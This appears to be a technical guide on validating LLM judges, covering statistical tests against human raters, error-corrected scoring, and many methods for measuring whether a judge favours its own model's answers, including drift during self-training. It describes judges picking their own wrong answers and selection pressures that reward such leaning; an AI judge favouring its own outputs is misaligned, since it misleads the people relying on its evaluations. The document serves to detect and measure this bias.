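A team can ask whether replacing one person on a panel of raters with the judge would make the panel less reliable, rather than whether agreement is high. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) introduced a statistical test for this, which leaves out each annotator in turn and checks whether the judge agrees with the others about as well as that annotator did. The test requires the same people to label every item, which rarely happens when a large crowd does the rating.

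Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, remove that requirement. Their test works like this:

1. Draw a random sample of items, with replacement, as large as the original set.
2. For each item, draw a panel of at least three human ratings.
3. Make a second panel by replacing one of those ratings, chosen at random, with the judge's.
4. Measure agreement across all the human panels, $R_h$, and across all the mixed panels, $R_m$.
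5. Repeat many times. The judge passes if $R_m + \varepsilon$ exceeds $R_h$ in at least 95% of the repeats.

The team measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as kappa does but allows any number of raters. The margin ε is how much agreement a team will give up for cheaper labels. By default it is a tenth of the human disagreement, $0.1(1-R_h)$, where $R_h$ is the agreement among people, with an adjustment for panel size. If people agree at 0.60, the margin is 0.04, so agreement in the mixed panels may fall to 0.56.

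Omar and colleagues tried 18 models as judges on 20 datasets. Judges passed the test in 71 of 201 combinations of judge and dataset with the default prompt, and in 95 with the best prompt for each judge. About 100 items were often enough for the test. They recommend it only where human agreement is at least 0.2, because below that there is little shared opinion for a judge to preserve.

A pass means that the judge can stand in for a typical annotator on that task. It doesn't show that a new version is better than the old one, since both may pass. To compare versions, Omar and colleagues suggest using the average agreement of the mixed panels. A pass also doesn't rule out taste drift. If the judge's own answers make up a small part of the set, it can favour them and still pass by agreeing with people well enough on the rest.

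### Testing a change on the same pairs

When two judges grade the same pairs, the pairs that both get right or both get wrong say nothing about which is better. McNemar's test uses only the others. Suppose that, of 1,000 pairs, both judges are right on 640 and both are wrong on 210. The new judge alone is right on 90, and the old one alone on 60. Accuracy has risen from 70% to 73%. If the judges were equally good, the 150 disputed pairs should split about evenly, and the test statistic is

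$$z = \frac{90-60}{\sqrt{90+60}} \approx 2.45$$

A difference this large would arise by chance about 1.4% of the time. The 95% interval for the gain runs from about 0.6 to 5.4 points. If the team treated the two accuracies as coming from separate samples, z would be only about 1.5, and they might dismiss a real improvement.

The calculation assumes that the pairs are independent. If several pairs share a question, the team should resample whole questions instead. The calculation also assumes that the team chose the new judge before looking at these results.

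A significant gain is good evidence that the judge has improved, but it may also have drifted. For example, in 50 of the 60 pairs that only the old judge got right, the new judge might have wrongly picked its own model's answer. The 60 losses and 90 gains should therefore be broken down by who wrote the better answer.

### Counting the undecided pairs

McNemar's test needs a verdict from both judges, so a team may drop the pairs that either judge left undecided, but this can hide a lot. One example is Gemma-4 4B, the self-trained judge that De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues tested. During training, it ranked its own arguments, eight at a time, about moral dilemmas from nineteenth-century novels.

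Both versions of the judge reached a verdict on 6,433 of the 15,000 human-written pairs in the test. Accuracy on those pairs barely changed (95% interval for the change: −0.5 to +0.1 points). An interval this narrow implies that the two versions gave opposite verdicts on only about 100 of them.

But the judge reached a decision less often. Explicit ties rose from 3.6% to 8.8% of all pairs, and presentation flips from 29.9% to 38.5%. The loss is clear when accuracy is worked out over all the pairs:

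| Judge | Undecided (% of all pairs) | Right (% of decided pairs) | Right (% of all pairs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4 4B before training | 33.5 | 78.5 | 52.2 |
| Gemma-4 4B after training | 47.3 | 82.2 (shared pairs only) | at most 45.1 |
| Gemma-4 31B, for comparison | 10.7 | 80.4 | 71.8 |

The last column is calculated from the published figures. After training, the judge decided about 7,905 pairs. It was right on about 5,288 of the 6,433 shared pairs, and even if it was right on all of the other 1,472, its total would be 6,760 out of 15,000. Accuracy on decided pairs also understates the larger model's advantage. The larger model is only 2 points more accurate than the untrained small one on the pairs each decided, but its share of correct verdicts across the whole set is almost 20 points higher.

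How much the extra ties matter depends on how a team scores them. If a tie counts as half right, the small judge scores 69.0% before training and at most 68.7% after, so the drop could be as small as 0.3 percentage points. A team should choose its scoring rule before it sees the results, and report wins, losses, ties and flips separately.

When the same model answered ambiguous moral questions itself, reversing the order of the options changed its choice in 6.6% of cases, down from 14.3%. But its accuracy at matching fables to their morals fell from 56.5% to 53.4%. Neither result would have predicted how it behaved as a judge.

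All 15,000 pairs were human-written, so they can't show whether the judge came to favour its own arguments. It may have graded those differently. On the human-written arguments, its overall verdict matched its verdict on rhetoric most often, but on its own arguments it matched rhetoric least often and dialectic (how well an argument deals with objections and helps to settle the issue) most often.

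### Recalibrating the judge between rounds

When training stalled, VeriFine had experts score new cases from the latest model, and an AI agent revised the judge's rubric to match their scores. Once these revisions stopped helping, the experts reviewed the remaining disagreements alongside the judge's explanations. They could correct the judge, clarify the rubric or change their own scores.

Over the rounds of calibration, the correlation between human scores and those of the main judge, Claude Opus 5 with the rubric, rose from 0.55 to 0.85. Without this calibration, the same underlying model reached 0.67. The small judge, which learns from the main one, recovered from a correlation of 0.07 to 0.74 on the hard scenes.

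When experts revise their scores after reading the judge's explanations, agreement can rise because the experts have moved toward the judge. Zhou and colleagues guarded against this by having a second group of annotators score the test cases without seeing the judge's scores. They then froze those labels and kept them out of rubric revision and model selection. These precautions make the improvement credible, although the second group may have learned conventions that the experts had settled with the judge's help.

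Because the two projects differ in task, model size and method, they aren't a controlled comparison of training with and without people. VeriFine's judge is also separate from the model it grades, so its results can't show whether human recalibration reduces self-preference.

### Correcting a reported score for the judge's errors

Human labels can also correct the scores that a judge produces. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses two error rates, estimated on answers that both people and the judge have graded. Sensitivity, $q_1$, is the share of good answers that the judge passes, and specificity, $q_0$, is the share of bad answers that it rejects. If the judge passes a share $p$ of all answers, the estimated share that are really good is

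$$\hat\theta = \frac{p+q_0-1}{q_0+q_1-1}$$

Suppose 60% of a model's answers are good. The old judge has a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.80, so it passes 59% of them. The new judge has a sensitivity of 0.93 and a specificity of 0.60, so it passes 71.8%. The formula gives 60% for both judges if the team uses each judge's own error rates. If the team reuses the old rates for the new judge, it gets almost 80% and reports a large improvement even though the answers haven't changed. Each new judge version therefore needs its own calibration. If the judge is more lenient toward its own model's answers, each answering model needs separate rates as well.

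The error rates are estimates too, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* includes that uncertainty in its confidence intervals. These can be very wide because dividing by $q_0+q_1-1$ magnifies every error when the judge is weak. In one experiment in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026), the intervals from this formula, the Rogan–Gladen correction, were 0.76 to 0.96 wide for a win rate that can only lie between 0 and 1.

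Prediction-powered inference gave intervals 0.35 to 0.44 wide. It takes the judge's average score over all the answers and adds the average human score minus the judge's average score on the labelled ones. If the judge passes 72% of 5,000 answers, and on 200 labelled ones it passes 71% while people pass 60%, the corrected estimate is 72 + (60 − 71) = 61%. Both methods treat the human labels as correct, so any errors the raters share carry over into their estimates.

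### When the judge outgrows its raters

Human raters can also favour long, fluent answers, and a judge with the same bias will agree with them more often because of it. One way to check the raters is to include, without telling them, some pairs where the correct answer is known and the wrong one is longer and more fluent. How often they choose the wrong answer gives an estimate of their error rate. On hard questions, raters may need enough time to work out the answer or a reference solution, which Zheng and colleagues provided for some mathematics and reasoning questions.

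Model-written text can also influence raters directly. Zheng and colleagues showed GPT-4's explanation to raters who had voted differently from GPT-4. The raters found the explanation reasonable in 75% of these cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%. Some were probably correcting a mistake, and others may have given up a sound opinion. There is less evidence on whether everyday use of chatbots has changed what people like to read. If it has, agreement could rise over the years even if the judge stayed the same, so it would be sensible to include some old pairs in each new round of rating.

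A judge that becomes better than its raters eventually stops gaining agreement with them and may lose some. Suppose people reliably prefer the wrong answer on 15% of pairs, because it sounds more expert, and the right one on the rest. A perfect judge agrees with them on 85% of pairs, while a judge that makes the same mistakes agrees on all of them. Adding raters won't help, since they all make the same error. Close to the human ceiling, a judge could therefore lose agreement by improving or gain it by learning people's mistakes.

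At that point the team needs labels that depend less on opinion, such as known answers or whether code runs. If there are none, experts can re-examine a sample of pairs at length without knowing which verdict came from the judge. The sample has to include pairs where the judge and the raters agreed. If the experts review only the disagreements, every human label they overturn counts in the judge's favour, and the mistakes the judge shares with the raters go unnoticed.

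## Measuring how far a judge favours its own answers

A judge's raw self-preference rate depends heavily on how good its own answers are. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models answer 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without seeing which model wrote them. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answer above 99.4% of the others, while Qwen 3.5 122B did so for 30.2%. But the eight judges together gave Opus's answers an average rank of 1.89 and Qwen's 6.52, so the two rates would have differed widely even if both judges had been impartial.

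Comparing a judge's support for its own side with its support for others has the same flaw. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) calculated this difference for four model families in *Who Judges Matters*. The difference had a 0.95 correlation with the strength of each family's answers, so it measured quality far more than bias.

### Earned and unearned self-preference

Among the pairs where the gold labels favour the judge's own answer, let $E$, the earned rate, be the share in which the judge picks it. Let $U$, the unearned rate, be the same share among the pairs where its own answer is worse. Let Acc be the share of all pairs in which the judge's own answer is truly better. Despite its name, Acc describes the model as a writer and not as a judge. The raw self-preference rate is then

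$$\text{SP} = \text{Acc}\cdot E + (1-\text{Acc})\cdot U$$

A perfect judge would pick its own answer in exactly a share Acc of the pairs. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* therefore defines bias as the difference between the two:

$$\text{Bias} = \text{SP}-\text{Acc} = (1-\text{Acc})\cdot U - \text{Acc}\cdot(1-E)$$

The first term is the share of pairs in which the judge picks its own answer although the other is better, and the second is the share in which it picks the other answer although its own is better. Because one is subtracted from the other, they can cancel. Suppose the judge's own answers are better in 70% of pairs, and the judge ignores the text and picks its own answer at random 70% of the time. The first term is 0.30 × 0.70 = 0.21 and the second is 0.70 × 0.30 = 0.21, so the bias is zero, the same as for a perfect judge.

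An even-handed judge can also appear biased. Suppose a judge is right 70% of the time, whoever wrote the better answer. If its own answers are better in 80% of pairs, its bias score is 0.06 − 0.24 = −0.18, and it seems to underrate them. If they are better in only 20%, the score is +0.18. A team that reports only the bias score could therefore mistake a change in the competing answers for a change in the judge, so it should always report $E$ and $U$ as well.

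### Discrimination and leaning

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people tell a signal from noise, can be used to interpret the two rates together. Here the signal is that the judge's own answer is better, so the earned rate is the hit rate and the unearned rate is the false-alarm rate. The theory assumes that each pair gives the judge some amount of evidence in favour of its own answer, and that the judge picks that answer when the evidence passes a threshold.

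A judge can change in two ways. It can get better at separating the two kinds of pair, or it can move its threshold. Let $z$ convert a rate into standard deviations of a normal curve, so that $z(0.5)=0$ and $z(0.84)\approx 1$. Discrimination, $d'$, and the criterion, $c$, are

$$d' = z(E)-z(U), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(E)+z(U)]$$

A higher $d'$ means better discrimination, whoever wrote the better answer. A criterion of zero means that the judge leans neither way, and a negative one means that it leans toward its own answers. For an old judge and two possible successors, the figures might be:

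| Judge (invented numbers) | Earned | Unearned | Accuracy, own answer better in 70% of pairs | Accuracy, balanced set | $d'$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 1.37 | −0.16 |
| A | 0.82 | 0.28 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 1.50 | −0.17 |
| B | 0.90 | 0.467 | 0.79 | 0.717 | 1.36 | −0.60 |

On the 70% set, both successors agree with the gold labels 79% of the time, up from 77%. Judge A has improved, but Judge B is no better than the old judge at telling good answers from bad (the small difference in $d'$ is rounding) and only picks its own answers more often. This adds 0.10 × 0.70 = 0.07 to its agreement rate from pairs where its own answer is better and subtracts 0.167 × 0.30 = 0.05 from the others, for a net gain of 2 points. At these rates, drift raises measured agreement whenever the judge's own answers are better in more than about 62.5% of pairs.

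B's leaning is close to the best possible for accuracy on that test set. If the judge's own answer is better in a share $p$ of the pairs, the criterion that gives the highest accuracy is $\ln[(1-p)/p]/d'$. For $p$ = 0.70 and the old judge's $d'$, that gives −0.62, and B's criterion is −0.60. Because the judge's own answer is usually better on this set, favouring it in close cases raises accuracy. So a team that selects or trains judges for agreement on a set like this will tend to get judges like B, whose advantage will disappear once the rival answers are stronger.

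Language models shift their criterion in this way when a prompt gives them a reason. In *Represented but misread* (2026), telling models that 80% of the texts were AI-written, rather than 20%, moved the criterion toward answering "AI" in 48 of 72 comparisons. In the other 24 it did not move, because the model gave nearly every text the same answer whichever percentage it was told. The criterion therefore depends on both the model and the prompt, which is another reason to give both checkpoints the same prompt.

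Whether the hit and false-alarm rates rise or fall is often enough for a first reading. *Over-Personalization Is a Decision Failure* (2026), which studies when models wrongly apply a user's stored preferences, treats hits and false alarms that rise together as a sign of bias. Rising false alarms with falling hits suggest lost sensitivity. A judge can show both problems at once, and the team then needs $d'$ and $c$ to measure each separately.

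These formulas assume that the evidence is equally spread in both kinds of pair. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, found unequal spreads for three language models on factual questions. When the spreads are equal, plotting $z(E)$ against $z(U)$ as the threshold moves gives a line with a slope of 1, but the slopes in the paper's main results were between 0.52 and 0.84. If the slope were 0.7 and the old judge moved only its threshold until its unearned rate matched B's 0.467, its earned rate would be 0.875. Its calculated $d'$ would fall from 1.37 to 1.23 even though its underlying ability had not changed.

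If the judge's output probabilities are available, a team can avoid this problem by calculating the area under the curve (AUC). This is the chance that the judge puts more probability on its own answer in a random pair where that answer is better than in a random pair where it is worse. AUC doesn't depend on a threshold, so *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) uses it to check sensitivity. Both checkpoints should run at the same sampling temperature, because changing the temperature changed both AUC and criterion in Cacioli's tests.

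### Balancing the test set by author

On a balanced set, in which the judge's own answer is better in half the pairs, B's apparent gain becomes a loss of more than 3 points. A team doesn't have to throw pairs away to get this figure, because it can calculate it from the two rates:

$$\text{Balanced accuracy} = \frac{E + (1-U)}{2}$$

A judge that always picks its own answer scores 0.5 on this measure, however good its answers are.

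It is hard to find enough pairs in which the judge's own model gave the worse answer, especially when that model is strong. Adding stronger rivals helps, but the result depends heavily on which rivals are used. On multiple-choice questions, Chen and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-70B picked its own wrong answer over a right one from GPT-4o 10.9% of the time, but over a right one from the much smaller Llama-3.2-1B 90.0% of the time. A team that changes rivals between checkpoints to balance its set could therefore create or hide a large change in the unearned rate. Both checkpoints should be tested against the same rivals, with results reported separately for each rival.

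In self-training, which answers count as the judge's own also changes from one checkpoint to the next. The crossed table solves this too. Both checkpoints grade the old model's answers and the new model's answers, each paired with the same rivals, and the team calculates $E$ and $U$ for each of the four combinations of judge and answer source.

Drift as large as B's is much easier to detect than an improvement as small as A's. With 100 losing pairs for each judge, the rise in the unearned rate from 0.30 to 0.467 is about 2.5 standard errors. A team would need roughly 3,000 pairs of one kind and 4,000 of the other for A's 2-point changes to reach two standard errors. It would need fewer if both judges graded the same pairs, but with a few hundred pairs it can still detect serious drift and miss a real improvement.

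### The DBG score

For essays and advice, where no answer key exists, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, proposed the DBG score, the difference between a biased judge and a gold one. Suppose an answer from the judge's own model is better than the rival's by $\delta$, and the judge adds a bonus $b$ to its own. With $\sigma$ as the logistic function, which turns a score gap into a probability, and the average taken over all questions, the score is

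$$\text{DBG} = \text{average of } [\,\sigma(\delta+b)-\sigma(\delta)\,]$$

In practice, this is the win rate the judge gives its own answers minus the win rate a gold panel gives them, so it is another version of SP − Acc. The panel was GPT-4o-mini, Gemini-1.5-Flash and DeepSeek-V3, none from the model families being tested. The team used 500 questions from each of three datasets and averaged each judge's probabilities over both answer orders.

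Without the gold score, a judge can seem to overrate its own answers when it underrates them overall. Against Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct gave its own answers a win rate of 52.3%, while Llama gave them 50.0%. The gold panel gave them 54.5%, so Qwen's DBG score was −2.2 points. But a score near zero doesn't rule out unfair self-preference in some pairs. A judge that picked its own answer in 70% of the pairs it should win and 31% of those it should lose would get the same score.

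The formula also assumes that the judge assesses quality as well as the panel does and differs only by the bonus, which is doubtful for small models. Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct had a DBG score of 41.7 points against the same 70B rival, while the 14B version scored 2.1. If the panel gave the smallest model's answers 8% of the wins, a judge that picked winners at random would give them 50%, for a DBG score of 42 points without any favouritism. Larger models may therefore appear less biased partly because they are better judges.

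The gold labels also contain errors. On 100 questions, the panel gave one model a win rate of 66% and people gave it 63%, but the two agreed on the winner for only 74 questions. The win rates were close because most of the disagreements cancelled out. If a judge and the panel disagree on a quarter of 500 pairs, the standard error of the DBG score is about 2 points, so a score of 2 or 3 points is weak evidence that the judge favours its own answers.

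It may seem natural to compare two checkpoints by subtracting one DBG score from the other. But if both grade the same pairs, the gold win rate is the same in both scores and drops out:

$$\text{DBG}_{\text{new}}-\text{DBG}_{\text{old}} = \text{SP}_{\text{new}}-\text{SP}_{\text{old}}$$

That is just the change in the raw rate, which can rise because of improvement or drift. If each checkpoint instead grades its own latest answers, the quality gap changes as well. A bonus of 0.4 adds 9.9 points to the win rate when the answers are equally good, but only 3.6 points when the judge's own answer is ahead by 2. So a model's DBG score can fall as it learns to write better, even if its favouritism hasn't changed. The panel's labels are more useful for sorting the pairs into wins and losses, which lets the team compare $E$ and $U$.

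### Regression on independent scores

When judges score answers one at a time, there are no wins to count. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, a paper from Amazon, use a regression instead. It predicts the judge's score from an independent score for the same answer, with extra terms for authorship:

$$\text{judge's score} = \alpha + \delta_j + \beta_j S + \gamma_j\,[\text{own}] + \lambda\,[\text{same family}] + \eta_d + \text{error}$$

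$S$ is the average human score, and $\delta_j$ is judge $j$'s general leniency. The slope $\beta_j$ measures how closely the judge's scores follow the human ones, and $\eta_d$ accounts for differences between the graded qualities, such as completeness and helpfulness. The term of interest is $\gamma_j$, the points the judge adds to its own answers beyond what their human scores would predict. With a slope of 0.8 and a $\gamma$ of 0.25, an answer that people score at 0.5 gets 0.40 if another model wrote it and 0.65 if the judge did.

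In the study, nine models answered 596 prompts, and three trained people scored each of the 5,364 answers on six qualities. GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave their own answers higher scores than the human ratings justified. Two older Claude models showed almost no such effect. Llama 3 8B scored its own answers lower than the human ratings justified, mainly on faithfulness to the source text. Claude and GPT judges also favoured other models from their own families. The effects were small, around 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the models' average scores were so close that 0.02 could change their ranking.

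Spiliopoulou and colleagues' main results held up under several alternative analyses, including a correction for length, a curve instead of a straight line, and other models' scores instead of human ones. The greatest remaining weakness is noise in the human scores, where chance-corrected agreement averaged only 0.28. Noise flattens the estimated slope, so part of any real quality advantage is counted in $\gamma$. If the true slope is 0.8 but noise reduces the estimate to 0.5, a judge whose answers are really 0.05 better gets a false self-bias of 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.015, which is most of the reported effect. The method also assumes that people and the judge share their other tastes, so if a judge prefers a format that its own model uses, that preference will count as self-bias.

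To compare two checkpoints, a team can have both score the same answers and put the results into one regression, with a marker $T$ that is 1 for the new checkpoint and 0 for the old. The added terms are

$$T\,\big(\Delta\delta + \Delta\beta\, S + \Delta\gamma\,[\text{own}]\big)$$

Here $\Delta\delta$ is the change in leniency toward all answers, $\Delta\beta$ is the change in how strongly scores follow quality, and $\Delta\gamma$ is the change in the bonus for the judge's own answers. Improvement should show up in $\Delta\beta$ and drift in $\Delta\gamma$. The slope $\beta$ can also get steeper just because the judge spreads its scores more widely, so the team should check that the scatter around the line hasn't grown in proportion. The team should again compute confidence intervals by resampling whole prompts.

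Before measuring self-preference, it helps to check that each judge uses more than a small part of its scale. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, had ten models score sets of story elements that the same models had chosen from a fixed list, so there was no writing style to recognise. Their regression estimated self-preference at 0.18 points on a seven-point scale. On each quality, two of the judges had given at least 81% of their ratings to two adjacent scores. When those judges were excluded, the estimate fell to 0.003.

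The judge should also not see who wrote each answer, because Chae and colleagues found that selections labelled "your own selection" scored about 0.4 points higher than those labelled "another language model", regardless of who had made them.

### Tests with known answers

Tasks with known answers avoid the noise in human scores. Chen and colleagues had 11 models judge their own answers against those of seven fixed rivals on 500 mathematics problems, 1,000 multiple-choice questions and a set of programming tasks. Models that solved more of the problems were also better judges, with correlations between 0.71 and 0.90. These stronger models also picked their own answers more often, but most of that preference was justified. In the mathematics comparisons where only one answer was right and Qwen2.5-72B chose its own, that answer was correct about 97% of the time.

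That 97% is the share of the judge's votes for itself that were correct, which is different from the earned rate $E$. It rises as the judge's own answers improve, even if its judging doesn't, so a high figure doesn't rule out drift. A model whose answer is the right one in 95% of pairs would score 95% by voting for itself every time.

The paper's "harmful self-preference propensity" measures unearned self-preference, or how often a judge picks its own wrong answer over another model's right one. On mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B did so 86% of the time, averaged across rivals. Its raw self-preference rate was 55%, because that figure also covers questions that both models got right or both got wrong. Stronger models made fewer mistakes, but when they did answer wrongly, they tended to favour their own answer more often. This tendency was clear on mathematics and multiple-choice questions and less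 clear on code.

Few such cases exist for a strong model, so the 86% is imprecise. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* repeated the test on 20 wrong answers from this model, using the judge's probabilities, and found a rate of 54%. It also found that judges often chose other models' wrong answers to the same questions, so not all of the unearned rate is favouritism.

The judges included two versions of Llama 70B, 3.1 and the later 3.3, which makes it possible to look at a real upgrade:

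| Questions | Judge accuracy (%), 3.1 → 3.3 | Raw self-preference (%), 3.1 → 3.3 | Unearned rate (%), 3.1 → 3.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 78.2 → 82.2 | 40.6 → 38.3 | 39.4 → 34.3 |
| Multiple choice | 70.1 → 79.8 | 39.1 → 57.5 | 52.2 → 73.4 |
| Programming | 65.0 → 73.7 | 37.0 → 35.1 | 67.6 → 44.1 |

The new version's accuracy rose by 4 to 10 points on every set, which would normally be enough to conclude that it is the better judge. On mathematics and programming the unearned rate also fell, as it should for an improved judge. The multiple-choice results follow the pattern judge B would produce. The unearned rate rose by 21 points, and although accuracy rose against six of the seven rivals, it fell from 78.9% to 68.6% against GPT-4o, the strongest.

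The later version's unearned rate can rise without drift, because the two versions got different questions wrong and the later one may have been left with harder cases. The later version may also have declared fewer ties. A tie counts as not choosing one's own answer, so declaring fewer ties can raise both the earned and the unearned rate even if the judge favours its own answers no more than before. A team running this test on its own checkpoints should therefore report how often the judge chose its own answer, the rival's answer or a tie, with separate figures for winning and losing pairs. It should also report the pairs that both versions lost as a separate group.

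Both checkpoints should also do the same amount of reasoning before giving a verdict. Qwen2.5-7B's unearned rate on mathematics fell from 56.9% to 19.3% when it could reason step by step first. That is a far larger change than most retraining would produce.

### Measuring bias without gold labels

A team without gold labels can keep the answer fixed and change the judge. Ansari and colleagues compared the rank each judge gave its own answer with the average rank the seven other judges gave it. All eight judges ranked their own answers higher than the others did, by 1.22 places on average. The difference was 0.73 places for Qwen 3.5 122B, whose 30.2% win rate had looked modest, and 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

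Opus ranked its own answers 0.97 places higher than the other judges did. This was nearly the maximum possible, because the other judges already ranked those answers at about 2.0 on average, only one place from the top. As a model's answers approach the top of the ranking, the maximum bias that can be measured shrinks.

Awuni and colleagues made the same kind of correction for families of models. They compared how much the Qwen judge supported Qwen's answers with how much the other families' judges did. The flawed comparison within each judge gave a bias of 0.160 for Qwen and −0.004 for Yi, but both came to 0.076 when the answers were held fixed.

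This method treats the other judges' average as the true quality. A judge that is right where the others are wrong will look biased, and a taste that all the judges share won't show up. Ansari and colleagues had not finished their comparison with doctors' rankings, so their figures measure disagreement between models rather than error.

A team can also look only at pairs of about equally good answers, where quality can't explain a consistent preference. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, built such pairs from the scores of two strong models. They counted how often each of 20 judges picked its own answer in both presentation orders, then subtracted how often the judge picked a given answer in both orders when other models had written both answers. LongCat-Flash-Chat scored 0.741 − 0.434 = 0.307, a strong leaning toward its own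 answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.193 − 0.422 = −0.229, a leaning away from its own. Eight judges favoured their own answers, nine leaned away from them and three scored close to zero.

One of the three was Llama-3.2-3B, which scored 0.007 − 0.007. It almost never picked the same answer in both orders, so it had no consistent preference to measure. To guard against this, Yang, Hu and colleagues also test judges on pairs where one answer is much better, and they interpret a judge's bias score only if it gets at least 80% of those pairs right. A team comparing two checkpoints can run both tests on each, using the same equal-quality pairs to check whether the judge's preference for its own answers has changed and the same unequal pairs to check whether it can still tell good answers from bad.

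## Ruling out incompetence and a liking for familiar text

A judge that picks its own wrong answer over a right one may be unable to grade the question rather than biased toward itself. The unearned rate covers only questions that the judge's own model got wrong, and a model that can't solve a problem often can't check a solution to it either. A judge that guessed on all of these questions would have an unearned rate of 50% without favouring its own answers. Yang, Hu and colleagues' competence check uses pairs with a large quality gap, so it doesn't rule this out. A judge can pass it and still guess on hard pairs.

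### Swapping in another model's wrong answer

In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues replace the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. They call this control the Evaluator Quality Baseline:

1. Take a question on which the judge's own answer loses to a rival's answer under the gold label.
2. Find another model whose answer to that question also loses to the same rival answer. This is the matched control answer.
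3. Have the judge compare its own answer with the rival's, and record the probability it gives to its own.
4. Have it compare the control answer with the rival's, and record the probability it gives to the control. If there are several controls, average them.
5. Subtract the second probability from the first.
6. Average the differences over all the questions, and run a paired t-test to see whether the average is above zero.

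If $s(a,r)$ is the probability that the judge gives to answer $a$ over rival answer $r$, the calculation for $N$ questions is

$$\Delta = s(\text{own},r)-s(\text{control},r), \qquad t = \frac{\text{mean of }\Delta}{\text{standard deviation of }\Delta\,/\sqrt{N}}$$

Suppose a judge gives its own wrong answers an average probability of 0.48 over 100 questions, and the control answers 0.43. Its unearned rate is 48%, but only 5 percentage points of that are specific to its own answers. If the per-question differences have a standard deviation of 0.30, the standard error is 0.03 and $t$ is about 1.7, which is borderline evidence of favouritism.

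The same subtraction helps when comparing checkpoints. Suppose the old checkpoint's unearned rate is 40% for its own wrong answers and 36% for the controls. If the new checkpoint's rates are 55% and 51%, the excess is still 4 points, so the increase probably comes from harder questions or weaker grading. If they are 55% and 37%, the excess has grown to 18 points, which suggests drift.

Roytburg and colleagues reran four earlier studies with this control, using 16 models, nine datasets and 37,448 pairs. On average the control removed about 90% of the measured unearned self-preference. In 44% of the experiments nothing remained, or the judge supported its own wrong answers less than the controls. Some of the results were:

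| Judge and questions | Unearned rate (%) | Excess over control (points) | Wrong answers tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B, mathematics (MATH500) | 54.1 | 20.0 | 20 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, mathematics (MATH500) | 30.6 | −5.1 | 144 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, open-ended requests (AlpacaEval) | 39.1 | 6.8 | 2,038 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, multiple choice (MMLU) | 46.8 | 7.3 | 109 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, multiple choice (MMLU) | 65.4 | 23.3 | 58 |
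| GPT-4, news summaries (XSUM) | 47.2 | −22.8 | 104 |

The reduction varied widely between judges around the 90% average. On MATH500 the average reduction was almost 99%, but seven of the 11 judges ended up below zero, which counts as a reduction of more than 100%. They offset judges such as Qwen2.5-72B, which fell only from 54 points to 20. That 20-point figure is based on only 20 wrong answers, and the published p-value implies a 95% interval of roughly 10 to 30 points.

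The control also helps explain why the later Llama 70B model had a higher unearned rate on multiple choice. If its remaining mistakes were just on harder questions, its support for the control answers should have risen too, but the excess of the unearned rate over that support grew from 7.3 to 23.3 points. The paper's separate figures for each rival are lower, averaging about 1 point for the old version and 12 for the new, but the excess rose against six of the seven rivals. On mathematics neither version had any excess, so the upgrade looks like plain improvement there, and like improvement combined with drift on multiple choice.

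Some of that excess could still come from agreement on the final answer. A judge that would answer C itself will favor any response that concludes C, and the control may have concluded D. Roytburg and colleagues repeated the test using only controls that reached the same wrong conclusion as the judge. The excess, averaged over mathematics, multiple choice and code, was 13.5 points for Llama-3.3-70B and 11.8 for Qwen2.5-32B, with standard errors of about 2.4. Since the conclusions were the same, these judges were probably responding to the reasoning or the wording.

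Letting the judge reason before its verdict can lower the raw unearned rate, but the benefit is less clear with the control in place. When Qwen2.5-7B reasoned first, its excess fell from 10.3 points to −4.8 on multiple choice but rose from 9.4 to 18.9 on mathematics, although the 9.4 figure comes from only 29 answers.

### Where the control can mislead

Two answers can both lose to the same rival without being equally bad. GPT-4's excess of −22.8 points on news summaries may reflect such a difference in quality. Its controls came from Llama-3.1-405B, DeepSeek-V3 and Hermes-3-405B, all newer than GPT-4, and their summaries may have been better than GPT-4's even where both lost. The result therefore doesn't show that GPT-4 is biased against its own writing. Across the whole study, the matching worked reasonably well, with a correlation of 0.85 between the win rates of judges' answers and those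 of their controls.

Models produced the gold labels for open-ended tasks, so any taste those models share affects which answers count as losses. The three labelling models agreed only moderately on the open-ended requests, truthfulness questions and translations, with kappas between 0.60 and 0.68.

Strong judges also make few mistakes, and the test can use only their mistakes. With 20 usable questions and the standard deviation of 0.30 from the example above, the standard error would be almost 7 points, so a team could easily miss a 10-point rise. The team can fix this by adding harder questions until the newest checkpoint fails often enough, and by having the old checkpoint answer and grade them too.

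### Pairs of equal quality

Yang, Hu and colleagues get around the shortage of mistakes by testing judges on pairs of answers that are about equally good. Even the strongest model produces many such answers. They built more than 1,000 pairs for each judge from 100 questions. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored every answer from 0 to 10 on five qualities, and two answers counted as equal if their average scores differed by no more than 0.25.

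That margin is narrow for such noisy scores. The two scoring models differed by 0.54 points on average when they graded the same answer, so many "equal" pairs must contain a real difference in quality. Three experts grouped 1,000 answers by quality, chosen mostly from difficult cases, and their groups matched the automatic labels for 79.8% of pairs. Random errors of this kind would mostly cancel out, but if the scoring models consistently underrate a judge's answers, a fair judge will seem to favour itself.

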